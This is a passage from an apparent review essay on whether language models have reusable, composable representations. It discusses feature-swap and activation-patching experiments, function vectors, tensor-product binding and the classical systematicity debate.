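6. They went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. Haiku answered "Sacramento".

"Sacramento" was the wrong answer to the prompt in the last step, which still mentioned Dallas, but it was correct for California. This suggests that the later layers used whatever place the earlier ones supplied. Swapping in places other than US states could also change the answer, though some of these swaps needed a stronger intervention.

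Lindsey and colleagues also found direct connections from the Dallas features to the Austin features, so Haiku seems to use both the two-step route through Texas and the direct one. The swap shows that the route through Texas can determine the answer, but not that Haiku relies on it alone.

The California features also came from another question about a capital. If some of them already represented the answer "Sacramento", the swap would have worked even without a general representation of California. A more convincing test would take the features from a text about surfing in California, and then ask about the state's largest city as well as its capital.

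### How much the replacement network captures

The features belong to a network that only approximates Haiku. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to reconstruct the output of the MLPs in that layer and later ones (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025, *Circuit Tracing*). The network is trained to reconstruct these outputs accurately with few features active at once. The version trained for Haiku has 30 million features, of which an average of about 235 are active at each token.

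No single figure measures how much of Haiku's behaviour this leaves unexplained. The network reconstructs Haiku's MLP outputs with a normalised error of 21.7%, where zero would be perfect. For a smaller, 18-layer model, the replacement predicted the same next token as the original only half the time, on prompts that the original got right without being very confident. In one representative analysis, the researchers traced 61% of the influence on the output back to the words of the prompt. The other 39% came from reconstruction errors, which they can't interpret.

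When the researchers study a particular prompt, they add these errors back in so that the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original. They also copy the original's attention patterns, so their method can't explain why attention moves information from one word to another. In Ameisen and colleagues' example, "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the method shows that the earlier "Sally" leads Haiku to write "Sally" again, but not how Haiku found that word.

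These gaps are less serious for the swap than for the tracing. The researchers used the replacement network to choose what to change, but they made the change in Haiku itself, so a bad choice would probably have produced nonsense or left the answer unchanged. The gaps still make it risky to generalise from the Dallas question to others. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are a biased sample of successes.

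The features can also be too specific to serve as the common states that the working definition requires. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger replacement networks seemed to produce even more specialised features. If Haiku has a common state for "during", it must be a group of features or something else that these features don't isolate. The "Texas" that Lindsey and colleagues swapped was also a group of features, which they had put together by hand.

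### Opposites in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The answer depends on an operation (finding the opposite), a word to apply it to and a language. They swapped each of the three separately.

| What they changed | Source of the new features | Haiku's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite to synonym | An English prompt asking for a synonym of "small" | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
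| "Small" to "hot" | An English prompt about "hot" | The opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| The language | A prompt in another language | The opposite of "small" in the new language |

The newsletter article *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* reports that the synonym was "little" with the English prompt. More impressively, features from an English prompt also led to suitable answers in Chinese. The two prompts share no words, so these features must represent something more general than the English words "synonym" and "hot".

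But the synonym swap worked only when the new features were much more active than normal. The researchers set them to six times their usual activity, and the answer began to change at about four times in all three languages. The prompt still asked for an opposite, so other parts of the network may have counteracted the change. The features may also have captured only part of how Haiku represents the request for a synonym.

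The model didn't use exactly the same features for all three prompts either. Of 27 features the researchers had classed as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were among the main contributors to the answer on all three. English also seems to be a default, because the shared features for "large" often have stronger direct effects on English words than on French or Chinese ones.

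Two operations, two words and three languages make twelve combinations. Haiku's original prompts covered three of them, and single swaps added six more. The remaining three are synonyms of "hot" in each language. Reaching those from the original prompts would require swapping the operation and the word together, but the researchers report only separate swaps.

### Moving a task to a new prompt

Lindsey and colleagues compare their synonym and opposite features to function vectors, which researchers had identified two years earlier. A function vector is a pattern of activity that makes a model perform a task, such as naming a country's capital, on whatever input it is given. In Evans's terms, the function vector for naming capitals resembles a single way of thinking "the capital of ..." that works for every country.

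Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, extracted these vectors from prompts that show a task by example, such as "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Italy:". They recorded what each attention head (one of the parallel attention operations in a layer) added at the last token, and averaged this over many prompts for the same task. They then gave the model examples with shuffled answers, which hid the task, and inserted the averages one head at a time. A few heads made the correct answer much more likely. The function vector is the sum of what those heads add:

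*v*(task) = sum of the chosen heads' average outputs on that task

In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, they used 10 of the 448 heads. They added the vector about a third of the way up the network while the model read a new prompt containing only an input word. Across six tasks, accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2 70B, a larger model from Meta. These figures cover only inputs that each model answered correctly when given ten examples.

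The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. Given the prompt 'The word "x", means', with a real word in place of *x*, GPT-J gave the word's opposite 1.5% of the time without the vector for opposites and 55.2% of the time with it.

Todd and colleagues then tried to build a new task from parts of old ones. Given a list of countries, a model might copy the first, copy the last, or name the capital of the first. Naming the capital of the last should then correspond to this sum:

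*v*(capital of last) = *v*(capital of first) + *v*(copy last) − *v*(copy first)

The table compares three ways of getting GPT-J to do such tasks: showing it ten examples, adding a vector extracted from the task itself, and adding a vector built from other tasks.

| Task, applied to the last word in a list | Ten examples | Extracted vector | Built vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the capital | 32% | 15% | 60% |
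| Capitalise the first letter | 75% | 76% | 95% |
| Give the plural | 90% | 28% | 29% |
| Give the past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| Give the opposite | 25% | 2% | 7% |
| Translate into French | 45% | 16% | 6% |

For capitals, the built vector did better than the examples, so GPT-J must to some extent represent which word to use separately from what to do with it. The low scores for plurals and past tenses are harder to interpret because the vectors extracted from those tasks did no better. The problem may be the extraction method rather than the way the tasks combine. For French, the built vector scored well below the extracted one, which is clearer evidence of a failure to combine.

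Later work found that the vectors depend on how a question is asked. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) extracted them from open-ended and multiple-choice questions. For open-ended questions, vectors for the same concept were similar even across two languages, but for multiple-choice questions, vectors for different concepts clustered together. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) found that vectors for the same concept are nearly orthogonal when they come from different question formats. Other attention heads represented the concept more consistently across formats, but they weren't the heads that most affected the model's answers.

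These findings are consistent with the success in ordinary sentences, because later layers may respond correctly to the opposite vector wherever a researcher inserts it, even if the model produces quite a different vector when it reads a multiple-choice question. The working definition requires a common state that occurs without intervention whenever the model processes the property. Function vectors show that later layers can use such a state, but not that the model regularly produces it.

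### Answers without a middle step

Haiku's shortcut from Dallas to Austin raises the possibility that a model sometimes skips the middle step. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, looked for this in 18 two-step tasks. These included giving the birth year of a film's director, translating a word's opposite into Spanish, naming the capital of the country where a landmark stands, and adding 100 to a number, then doubling the result. The prompts gave ten solved examples and a new input but never described the task, so a question about a film didn't mention directors.

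Even when Llama 3 3B, a small model from Meta, could do each step separately, it failed the combined task 20% to 100% of the time, depending on the task. On four of the tasks, the failure rate was 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model, 39% for the largest, and 18% for OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons before answering.

To see how the 3B model reached its correct answers, Khandelwal and Pavlick used the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to a vector from an earlier layer to show which words the model would predict if it stopped there. Like Wang and Sun, they scored the middle step's word by how high it ranked, with a score of 1 for first place. For each input, they took the highest score across all layers and question tokens. They left out six tasks because the model had solved fewer than ten examples of each.

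When the model translated a word's opposite into Spanish, the English opposite nearly always appeared before the Spanish word. When it gave the birth year of a film's director, the director's name almost never appeared. Across all tasks, 82% of the examples scored either below 0.1 or at least 0.5, so the middle step was usually either clearly visible or almost absent. Whether it appeared was only weakly related to the model's accuracy on a task (*r*² = 0.22).

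A better predictor was whether a single shift could take the model from question to answer. For each task, the researchers looked for one fixed vector that, added to any input's starting vector, would give a result close to the output vector for its answer. The better this worked, the less often the middle step appeared. The fit accounted for about 65% of the variation between tasks (*r*² = 0.65), and the figure was similar in four other models. The figure fell to 30% when the researchers used a different method to read the activations.

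A model that answers directly, without using a representation of the director, may still be applying one operation to many inputs, such as adding the same vector to every film title, rather than looking up each answer separately. But such a vector could fit well just because most film directors were born within a few decades of one another. If it always pointed to roughly the middle of the twentieth century, it would land fairly close to most of their birth years.

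Khandelwal and Pavlick also tried moving the middle step from one task to another. Suppose the model is translating the opposite of "philosophical" into German and the opposite of "bogus" into Spanish. If its activations in the German task represent only the opposite, "practical", copying them into the Spanish task should produce the Spanish for "practical". On average, copying greatly weakened the Spanish task's original answer and slightly favoured the expected one, but it favoured the German task's answer slightly more. The copied activations therefore represented both the middle word and something about what to do with it, so copying them did not swap the middle word alone. The effects were smaller where the middle step had been barely detectable, which supports the idea that the model was computing those answers in a different way.

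### The same swap on many questions

The Dallas result has held up well on larger sets of questions. Arora and colleagues studied 50 questions about state capitals in Llama 3.1 8B, analyzing neurons rather than the features of a replacement network. They sorted the neurons important to the Texas question into six groups, one of which prepares the model to say a capital.

Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, repeated the swap in Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, without training a replacement network. Their method gives each word a direction in the activations, based on the average effect that a change at that layer has on the model's output. If *o* and *n* are the directions for the old and new words, each of length 1, and *h* is the vector at one token, the swap is

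new *h* = *h* − (*h* · *o*) × *o* + *s* × |*h* · *o*| × *n*

This removes the part of *h* that points towards the old word and adds the new word's direction, with *s* setting the strength. In the Dallas question, Gemma gave "Austin" a probability of 92%. Replacing Texas with California at the word "Dallas" made it give "Sacramento" 89%. Across many questions about cities, the researchers redirected the answer 92% to 98% of the time.

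Their results varied more when the question had only one step and they swapped the word in the prompt itself. The table also shows the results of copying the whole vector from a prompt containing the new word.

| Task | Swapping one direction | Copying the whole vector |
|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 73% | 99% |
| Product to company | 45% | 95% |
| Word to opposite | 0% | 80% |
| English to French | 1% | 88% |

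Since copying the whole vector usually worked, the necessary information must have been present at that token, and the single direction failed to capture it. Zahedi and colleagues suggest this is because a direction averages over many contexts. An average works better for names, which mean much the same thing everywhere, than for a word like "flat", which has 24 senses in the dictionary they used. The zero for opposites is therefore poor evidence that Gemma can't reuse its representations of adjectives. But the success of copying the whole vector isn't good evidence that it can, because the copied vector might include the answer.

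In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Shalev Merin (2026) replaced several directions in the vector, but not all of it. Shalev Merin asked Qwen2.5-7B, Alibaba's open model, for the capital of the country containing a given city, without naming the country. Shalev Merin averaged the activations for cities in each of 25 countries and used the differences to find 24 dimensions that represent the country, after removing what came from the city's name alone. Replacing only those dimensions with their values for a city in another country changed the answer to that country's capital in 79% of 1,038 pairs, compared with 85% for the whole vector. Replacing random dimensions had almost no effect, and swaps between cities in the same country left the answer unchanged.

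Both studies also found a representation that the model apparently doesn't use. From the twelfth layer on, Shalev Merin could identify the country from the activations at the last token before the answer 92% to 100% of the time. Yet replacing the country there had no effect, and neither did replacing everything at that token through layer 20. The country matters at the city's name, where later tokens get their information. This complicates Khandelwal and Pavlick's results, because their score counts the middle step wherever the logit lens can read it, including places where the model may never use it.

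### The grid that a full test would fill

In nearly all of these experiments on places, the model has to name a capital. To test whether a model has a reusable representation of California, a researcher would swap it into many kinds of question. The table shows the answer she should get to each question about Texas after swapping in the representation of California.

| Place swapped in | Capital | Largest city | Joined the US | Pacific coast? |
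|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (still Texas) | Austin | Houston | 1845 | No |
| California | Sacramento | Los Angeles | 1850 | Yes |
| Illinois | Springfield | Chicago | 1818 | No |
| Oregon | Salem | Portland | 1859 | Yes |

A representation that carried only the word "Sacramento" would pass in the first column and fail in the others. The researcher should also swap the property, so that a question about the capital of Texas gets the answer "Houston", and then swap both at once. Evans's language of ten names and ten predicates has 100 sentences, and changing each into any of the other 99 gives 9,900 swaps. Of these, 900 change only the name, 900 change only the predicate, and 8,100 change both. A random sample would be enough if it included all three kinds.

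Two other studies cover more than one kind of question. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) showed a model pictures of national flags and asked six kinds of question about the country's capital, such as which administrative division contains it. It found that, across 40 cases, swapping only the country could change the final answer. *A Bounded Evaluation Protocol for Representational Systematicity* (2026) used 96 sets of seven sentences that differ in one respect at a time. It found that changing the model's representation of who fills which role altered the model's output more than matched control changes did.

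Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, built the fullest grid so far by crossing four functions, such as summing a number's digits, with ten programming languages. They excluded Python as a target because the models use it by default, which left 36 combinations.

To change a request for the sum of the digits into a request for their product, they estimated the difference from other languages only:

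edit = average over the other languages of [state(product, language) − state(sum, language)]

They added this edit to the model's state after it had read a request for a Java program that sums digits. They then stopped the model from looking back at the request, let it write the program, and ran six tests on the result. Because no Java prompt contributed to the edit, it couldn't have carried a ready-made Java solution. Edits to the programming language worked the same way. The researchers also started from a prompt that named neither a function nor a language and added an edit for each, which worked well in their four main models. Adding a third edit, for whether the program should use recursion or iteration, was much harder.

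| Study | Things or inputs | Properties or tasks | What the researchers swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues, places | A few places | Capital | The place |
| Lindsey and colleagues, opposites | 2 words in 3 languages | Opposite, synonym | Word, task or language, one at a time |
| Todd and colleagues | Many words | More than 40 tasks | The task |
| Zahedi and colleagues, cities | States and countries | Capital | The state or country |
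| Shalev Merin | 25 countries | Capital | The country |
| *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* | Countries, from their flags | 6 questions about the capital | The country, alone or with the capital |
| Christensen and colleagues | 4 functions | 9 languages | Function and language, separately and together |

Christensen and colleagues' result has limits. They chose three of their main models because these were the best of 26 at writing programs after losing access to the request, and they used only functions that the models could already write under that condition. The edits came from prompts with the same wording as the target prompt, which probably helped. The parts also weren't perfectly separate. When they used a Haskell program to change how a model wrote Java, the model wrote valid Java in a style closer to Haskell. Pythia, an older model with little training on code, failed the tests.

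The researchers also trained small transformers on an artificial language with the same structure. Two designs predicted the next token almost equally well, but combining two edits worked 99% of the time in the first and 9% in the second. As with the networks that draw the same skull, this difference was not visible in the output. The researchers looked only at the tokens just after the request, so the second design may keep a reusable state elsewhere.

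The training text names Sacramento as California's capital many times, so a successful swap shows that the model can retrieve a familiar fact by a new route. Even a full grid of states and capitals would not show that the model can combine California with a property it has never seen applied to California, an ability that matters for Evans.

Christensen and colleagues come closest to testing this, because they made up some of their algorithms as arbitrary sequences of steps. They showed a model one of these in one language, copied the resulting state into a prompt that named another language, and usually got a correct program. A related test on 40 cases, in which the language stayed the same, showed that Gemma-4-31B wasn't simply storing the text it had read. It reproduced the example word for word 39 times when it could still see it, but with only the transferred state it wrote 31 correct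 programs, none of them identical to the example. The fourth main model, RWKV-7, copied the example in 35 of 40 cases even from the transferred state, so a stored copy remains a plausible explanation for that model.

A similar test for places could define an invented property in the prompt. If a state counts as "dorric" when it has a Pacific coast, replacing Texas with California should change the answer to "Is it dorric?" from no to yes.

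## Keeping track of which property belongs to which object

A question about the capital of Texas concerns only one state. When a prompt describes two things, a model needs a reusable representation of each thing and each property, and it also has to keep track of which property belongs to which thing. Psychologists and AI researchers call this the binding problem. A model that couldn't keep track of this would fail the third condition of the working definition, even if it had a perfect set of common states.

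### Two scenes with the same sum

Suppose a network represents two colours and two shapes with these vectors:

- red = (1, 2)
- blue = (3, 1)
- cube = (1, 1)
- ball = (1, −1)

The simplest way to represent a scene is to add up the vectors for its objects and their properties. A red cube and a blue ball give (1, 2) + (1, 1) + (3, 1) + (1, −1) = (6, 3). A blue cube and a red ball give (3, 1) + (1, 1) + (1, 2) + (1, −1), which is also (6, 3). The network reuses the same vector for red in both scenes, but no later step can recover which object is red. Longer vectors wouldn't help, because the order of addition never changes the total.

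The philosopher David Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, points out that the same thing happens in Fodor and Pylyshyn's main example, a simple kind of network with one unit for each concept. "The girl loves John" and "John loves the girl" activate exactly the same units. A separate unit for each combination would tell the sentences apart, but that network would be like the speaker who learns Evans's 100 sentences one at a time.

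### Multiplying before adding

Smolensky (1990) proposed a general solution in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, work he had begun as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. He describes a structure as a set of roles and the fillers that occupy them. In the string "aba", the roles are first, second and third place, and the fillers are a, b and a. In the scene with two objects, the roles can be the cube and the ball, and the fillers can be their colours.

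The tensor product of two vectors contains every number in the first multiplied by every number in the second. To represent the red cube and the blue ball, a network multiplies each colour by its shape and adds the two grids:

```
red × cube      blue × ball        sum
 1    1           3   −3          4   −2
 2    2           1   −1          3    1
```

For the blue cube and the red ball, the same steps give 4 and 2 in the top row and 3 and −1 in the bottom row. The two scenes now have different representations.

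To find the colour of the cube in the first scene, the network multiplies each row of the sum by the cube's vector. The top row gives 4 × 1 + (−2) × 1 = 2, and the bottom row gives 3 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 4. Dividing by 2, which is the cube's vector multiplied by itself, gives (1, 2), the vector for red. With the ball's vector, the same calculation gives (3, 1), the vector for blue.

This works perfectly because the vectors for cube and ball are at right angles. If ball were (1, 0) instead, the calculation for the cube would return red plus half of blue. Smolensky proves that when a network reads out role *i*, the filler of another role *j* intrudes with a relative weight of

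(*r*ᵢ · *r*ⱼ) / (*r*ᵢ · *r*ᵢ)

where *r*ᵢ and *r*ⱼ are the vectors for the two roles. The network can avoid the intrusion by reading with a specially calculated vector, as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. In the altered example, multiplying by (0, 1) recovers red exactly.

A network with too many roles for this gets worse gradually. If the role vectors have random directions and 1,000 numbers each, Smolensky's formula implies that the expected interference becomes as strong as the right answer after about 40 bindings. With 4,000 numbers each, this happens after about 80. Tensor products are also large, since a filler and a role of 1,000 numbers each make a grid of a million numbers.

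### Parts that never appear separately

The final grid of 4, −2, 3 and 1 has no section that stands for the red cube. Fodor and McLaughlin (1991), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, first published in 1990, objected that such constituents are only imaginary. According to Chalmers, they argued that a process can respond to a representation's structure only if the parts are explicitly present, as words are in a sentence. Defenders of the language of thought make the same objection to van Gelder.

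Fodor and McLaughlin also objected that even if someone could wire a network to respond to imaginary parts, this would show only that systematic networks are possible. They wanted an explanation of why minds have to be systematic. The same architecture, they wrote, would equally permit a network that could represent *a* as standing in some relation to *b* if and only if it could represent the last of the Mohicans.

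Smolensky thought that symbolic structures often usefully describe what a network represents. He thought the processing itself consists of many small numerical influences acting at once, which rules about symbols can only approximate, and he never meant the network to run a program that manipulates symbols. Guarini's *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture* defends this division between two levels of description and argues that it lets a network be systematic without implementing a classical symbol system.

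The calculation that recovers red from the grid shows that imaginary parts can make a difference, because its result depends on the cube's colour. But it produces an explicit vector for red before anything else can happen. Chalmers accepts that a network that always had to extract the parts of its representations before using them would essentially be implementing a symbol system, so he tested whether a network could use the structure without extracting the parts.

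Chalmers used active sentences such as "John loves Michael" and their passive forms, such as "Michael is loved by John". With five choices each for subject, verb and object, there were 125 sentences of each kind. One network learned to compress every sentence into 13 numbers and to recover the words from them. He then trained a second network to turn the 13 numbers for an active sentence directly into the 13 numbers for its passive. He trained it on 75 pairs and tested it on the other 50 active sentences. All 50 results were correct when the first network decoded them. All 50 were also correct in a test from passive to active.

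A lookup table would have failed on the held-out sentences, so the second network must have responded to who loved whom, even though it never extracted "John" or "Michael". The test was slightly easier than the perfect score suggests, because the first network had practised compressing all 250 sentences, so only the change from active to passive was new. Chalmers also concedes that people can learn to form passives without hearing more than half of all possible sentences. But one working example is enough to answer the claim that imaginary parts can't affect what a network does.

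In reply to the second objection, Chalmers points out that a human brain might not be systematic either if its wiring were slightly different. What matters is whether normal development reliably leads to a systematic mind. Connectionists would therefore have to identify a property that makes networks systematic and explain how networks come to have it. He thought that by 1993 they had done only the first.

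The connectionist replies persuaded few defenders of the classical view. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* agrees that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument fails, but maintains that their conclusion survives the counterexamples of Smolensky, van Gelder and Chalmers. *On being systematically connectionist* reports that no major defender had conceded in print that connectionists had explained systematicity in a non-classical way.

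### Labels for people and countries

Nobody designs a language model to use tensor products, so researchers have to find out how it solves the binding problem. An influential starting point is *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023), which gave models prompts that placed each person in a country's capital, for example Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city Bob lives in.

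They proposed that a model attaches the same abstract label to a person and to that person's country. The labels are vectors, and the model simply adds them:

- activations at "Alice" = Alice + first label
- activations at "France" = France + first label
- activations at "Bob" = Bob + second label
- activations at "Thailand" = Thailand + second label

The model answers a question about Bob by finding the country with Bob's label. Addition failed for the cube and the ball, but it works here because a transformer keeps a separate vector at each token. If the transformer added all four vectors together, the total would again be the same whichever person lived in France.

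Feng and Steinhardt tested this mainly on LLaMA-30b, an early model from Meta. They first replaced the activations at one country with those from a prompt about a different country. The model then answered as if the first person lived in the new country, and its answers about the second person stayed the same. Next, they swapped the information about where each name stood in the text, which hardly affected the answers.

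Their most direct test switched only the labels. They estimated the difference between the second label and the first by averaging over 500 prompts, then added it to the activations for one item and subtracted it from those for the other.

| Labels switched | Accuracy on the first person | Accuracy on the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries only | 0% | 3% |
| Names only | 0% | 1% |
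| Names and countries | 97% | 99% |

Switching one set of labels made the model name the other person's city almost every time. Switching both sets made the labels match again and restored the normal answers, which damage to the activations couldn't explain. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

The labels also worked outside the task they came from. In a task with three people and three countries, Feng and Steinhardt removed the model's own labels, which reduced its accuracy to about chance, and then added labels taken from other tasks. Labels from a task about coloured shapes raised accuracy to 71%, and labels from a prompt that listed all the people before any of the countries raised it to 87%, compared with 88% for the model's own labels. So the labels can't be specific to names and countries, or depend on a name and its country being close together.

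In the two model families Feng and Steinhardt studied, only the larger models used the labels reliably. When two labels were too similar, accuracy fell to about 50%, the same as guessing. Labels from a task with longer biographical descriptions gave only 47% accuracy, where chance was 33%. In one question-answering task, the model used a different method, which they call direct binding.

### The first drink and the second drink

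Some later work suggests that the labels record order. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) used stories in which two people each fill a container. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The researchers then asked a model what one character believes a container holds. If that character couldn't have seen what went into the container, the right answer was "unknown".

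They found that Llama-3-70B marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. It then answers in two steps, which they call lookbacks. In each lookback, the model has put copies of the same label in two places. One copy, the address, is stored with useful information earlier in the text, and the other, the pointer, is stored at a later token. Attention matches the pointer with the address and brings the information forward.

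For a question about Carla and the cup, the first lookback uses the labels "second character" and "second container" to retrieve the label "second drink". The second lookback uses that label to retrieve the word "coffee".

To check this, the researchers copied the vector at the last token from another story into the original one. In the other story, Carla came first and filled her cup with tea. The layer they chose determined the answer:

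- In layers 34 to 52, the copied vector made the model answer "beer".
- From layer 56 on, it made the model answer "tea".

"Beer" is the wrong answer in the original story, and it doesn't appear in the other story. That answer makes sense only if the copied vector stood for "the first drink" and the model then looked up the first drink in the original story. By layer 56, the model had already retrieved the word, so the vector copied there represented "tea".

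When the prompt specified that one character could see the other, the model seemed to use a third lookback to infer what the observer knew. Prakash and colleagues are less certain about this step because they couldn't determine exactly what information the lookback retrieves from stories with only two characters. They found the same general mechanism in two other models. Each experiment used 80 stories that the model being tested already answered correctly, so the results don't measure how often it succeeds.

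This account is compatible with Feng and Steinhardt's finding that moving the names made no difference, because they moved the names only after the model had processed them. If the activations at "Bob" already carried a label meaning "second person", changing Bob's apparent location afterwards wouldn't change the label.

### Twenty groups in a row

A label for order is easy to use with two characters, but much harder with twenty. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that models then supplement it with two other methods. They used lists such as this one:

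"Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?"

They copied the last token's vector from a second prompt. In that prompt, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann. They arranged the two lists so that each possible method would give a different answer.

| Method | What the copied vector carries | Answer about the first list |
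|---|---|---|
| Positional | The place of the right pair (second) | Jam |
| Lexical | The name in the question (Ann) | Ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to the answer itself (pie) | Pie |
| None of these | Nothing that the model uses | Tea |

A transformer needs something like the reflexive method because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. If the question is "Who loves tea?", the answer is "Tim". The model processed "Tim" before it reached "tea", so the activations at "Tim" contain nothing about tea that a search could match. The model first has to find a pointer to Tim in another way.

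The copied vector might have contained the word "pie" itself. To rule this out, the researchers changed the second prompt so that Ann loved cod, which wasn't in the first list. Copying the vector from the same layer as before did not make the model answer "cod", but copying it from one layer later did. At the earlier layer, then, the vector held a pointer rather than the word itself, and the first list had no cod for it to point to.

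Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models with 2 billion to 72 billion weights. In lists of 20 groups, position almost completely determined the answer when it indicated the first or last group. When it indicated a group in the middle of the list, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers, and many of the other answers came from nearby groups.

The researchers then built a simple formula to predict how likely a model was to choose each group. The score for group *i* is

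score(*i*) = bell curve around the positional group + bonus if *i* is the lexical group + bonus if *i* is the reflexive group

The bell curve is narrow at the ends of the list and wide in the middle. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the formula's predictions scored about 0.95 for a small Google model. A version that used only an exact position scored 0.44, below the 0.50 from treating all 20 groups as equally likely.

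Longer texts made binding less reliable. Adding irrelevant sentences between the groups made little difference at first. But with 10,000 tokens of padding, the lexical method weakened, and information about position almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group. This may help explain why language models often overlook information in the middle of a long document.

The positional method has a limit like the one Beck describes in pigeons. It separates groups that are far apart but confuses neighbours, because of the way the model represents order. The model as a whole doesn't have to share this limit, because the other two methods can pick out a single group. A model that mixes up the ninth and tenth people in a long list may therefore still be able to represent either of them as loving pie. People who read the list once would probably make similar mistakes.

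### How a network learns to bind

Chalmers thought in 1993 that connectionists still had to explain how networks become systematic. Researchers can now follow this process in small transformers. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained one on short computer programs. A simplified example is:

```
k = 2
b = 7
j = k
w = j
#w:
```

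The last line is a query for the value of *w*. To answer it, the network has to follow *w* to *j*, *j* to *k*, and *k* to 2, and ignore *b*. The real programs had 17 lines and required up to four steps. The researchers trained the network on 450,000 of them and tested it on 49,000 others.

The model learned in three phases. In the first 800 training steps, it learned only to answer with a number, and it was right about 12% of the time. It then learned to give the number in the first line, or sometimes the second. This raised its accuracy to 56% because the programs often started with the number at the end of the chain. Much later, it learned to follow the chain, and its accuracy eventually rose above 99.9%.

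Swapping activations showed that the fully trained network stored numbers and variable names separately. Replacing only the 10 dimensions that carried a number changed the answer as predicted in 92% of cases, and replacing only the 26 dimensions that carried a variable's name did so in 87%. One attention head helped with both the second and third steps of a chain, as expected if the network reused an operation instead of learning each step separately.

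But the network kept using its shortcut when the answer was in the first line, sending that number almost directly to the end of the program. It followed the chain only when the shortcut would fail. The working definition requires the same operation for every pair, but this network used two different operations and still got a nearly perfect score. A researcher who tested only programs with the answer in the first line would have reached the wrong conclusion about how it worked.

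Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, asked why some networks learn shared labels and others don't. They trained small networks on sequences like "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the answer is "tall". The real sequences used arbitrary tokens and new pairings each time. They then swapped the two labels inside the network and counted how often the network gave the other answer.

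With a large vocabulary, in which any token could be a name or a property, the swap worked every time. With a vocabulary of only five tokens, it worked 23% of the time. It worked 44% of the time when each token had always been a name or always a property in training, but Li and Webb measured this on prompts that reversed those roles, which is much stranger than what people normally ask of a model. This makes the result less worrying for ordinary words, which also tend to have fixed roles ("Alice" is hardly ever an adjective).

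In a related task, the networks had to continue word patterns. For example, the correct continuation of "cat dog dog, pen cup" was "cup". When each word had a fixed role in training, the networks still answered nearly all ordinary test questions correctly, but swapping the pattern's internal state changed almost none of their answers.

Li and Webb also tried a network without attention, and the swap worked 100% of the time on the sequences with names and properties. So binding doesn't require a transformer. Fodor and McLaughlin were right that a network's architecture doesn't guarantee systematicity. But varied training data led quite different architectures to the same kind of solution, which is the sort of developmental explanation Chalmers wanted. So far this explanation covers only small networks trained on artificial sequences, and language models learn from much messier text.

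### Objects or places in a text

When the pairings in a prompt are arbitrary, successful binding is strong evidence that a model recombines representations. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to pair twenty people with twenty foods, far more than a model with a trillion weights could store one by one. The label swaps also show that the model uses the same kind of connection for many different pairs, which correct answers alone would not show.

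It is less clear what the model has bound. A label that means "second person mentioned" could connect two places in a text without the model representing Bob as someone who lives somewhere. Similarly, a cloakroom attendant can return each coat by matching its number to a guest's ticket, without knowing whose coat it is or what a coat is for.

Feng and Steinhardt's question gives some reason to think there is more to it than that. In the prompt, Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand, and the right answer was "Bangkok", which wasn't in the prompt. After finding the right country, the model had to combine it with something it had already learned. An attendant who only matched tickets couldn't do this. What the model had learned about Bangkok might still be only about words, but that is a separate problem from binding.

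Changing situations are a harder test because the first statement about someone may no longer be true. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, found a small group of attention heads in Gemma and Llama models that passes binding information along and uses the updated version to answer questions. The two families carry this information somewhat differently. Updating bindings requires more than storing the original order, but a model could do it by always using the latest sentence about someone.

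A researcher could test whether a model matches properties to objects by their order, using sentences in which that method gives the wrong answer. In "Of Sally and Mary, the latter is tall and the former is short", the first name goes with the second property. If the model identifies Sally as the one who needs the stool, it isn't simply matching the first name with the first property.

An even better test would mention the same girl in two ways. Suppose the prompt says that Sally sits by the window, that the girl by the door is tall, and that the girl by the window is short. A model that gives each phrase its own label has to connect "Sally" with "the girl by the window" to answer a question about Sally's height. The researcher could then change what the model represents about the girl by the window and see whether its answers about Sally change too. If they did, the label would be acting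 less like a cloakroom ticket and more like an Idea of a particular girl, in Evans's sense.

### Facts in the prompt and facts in the weights

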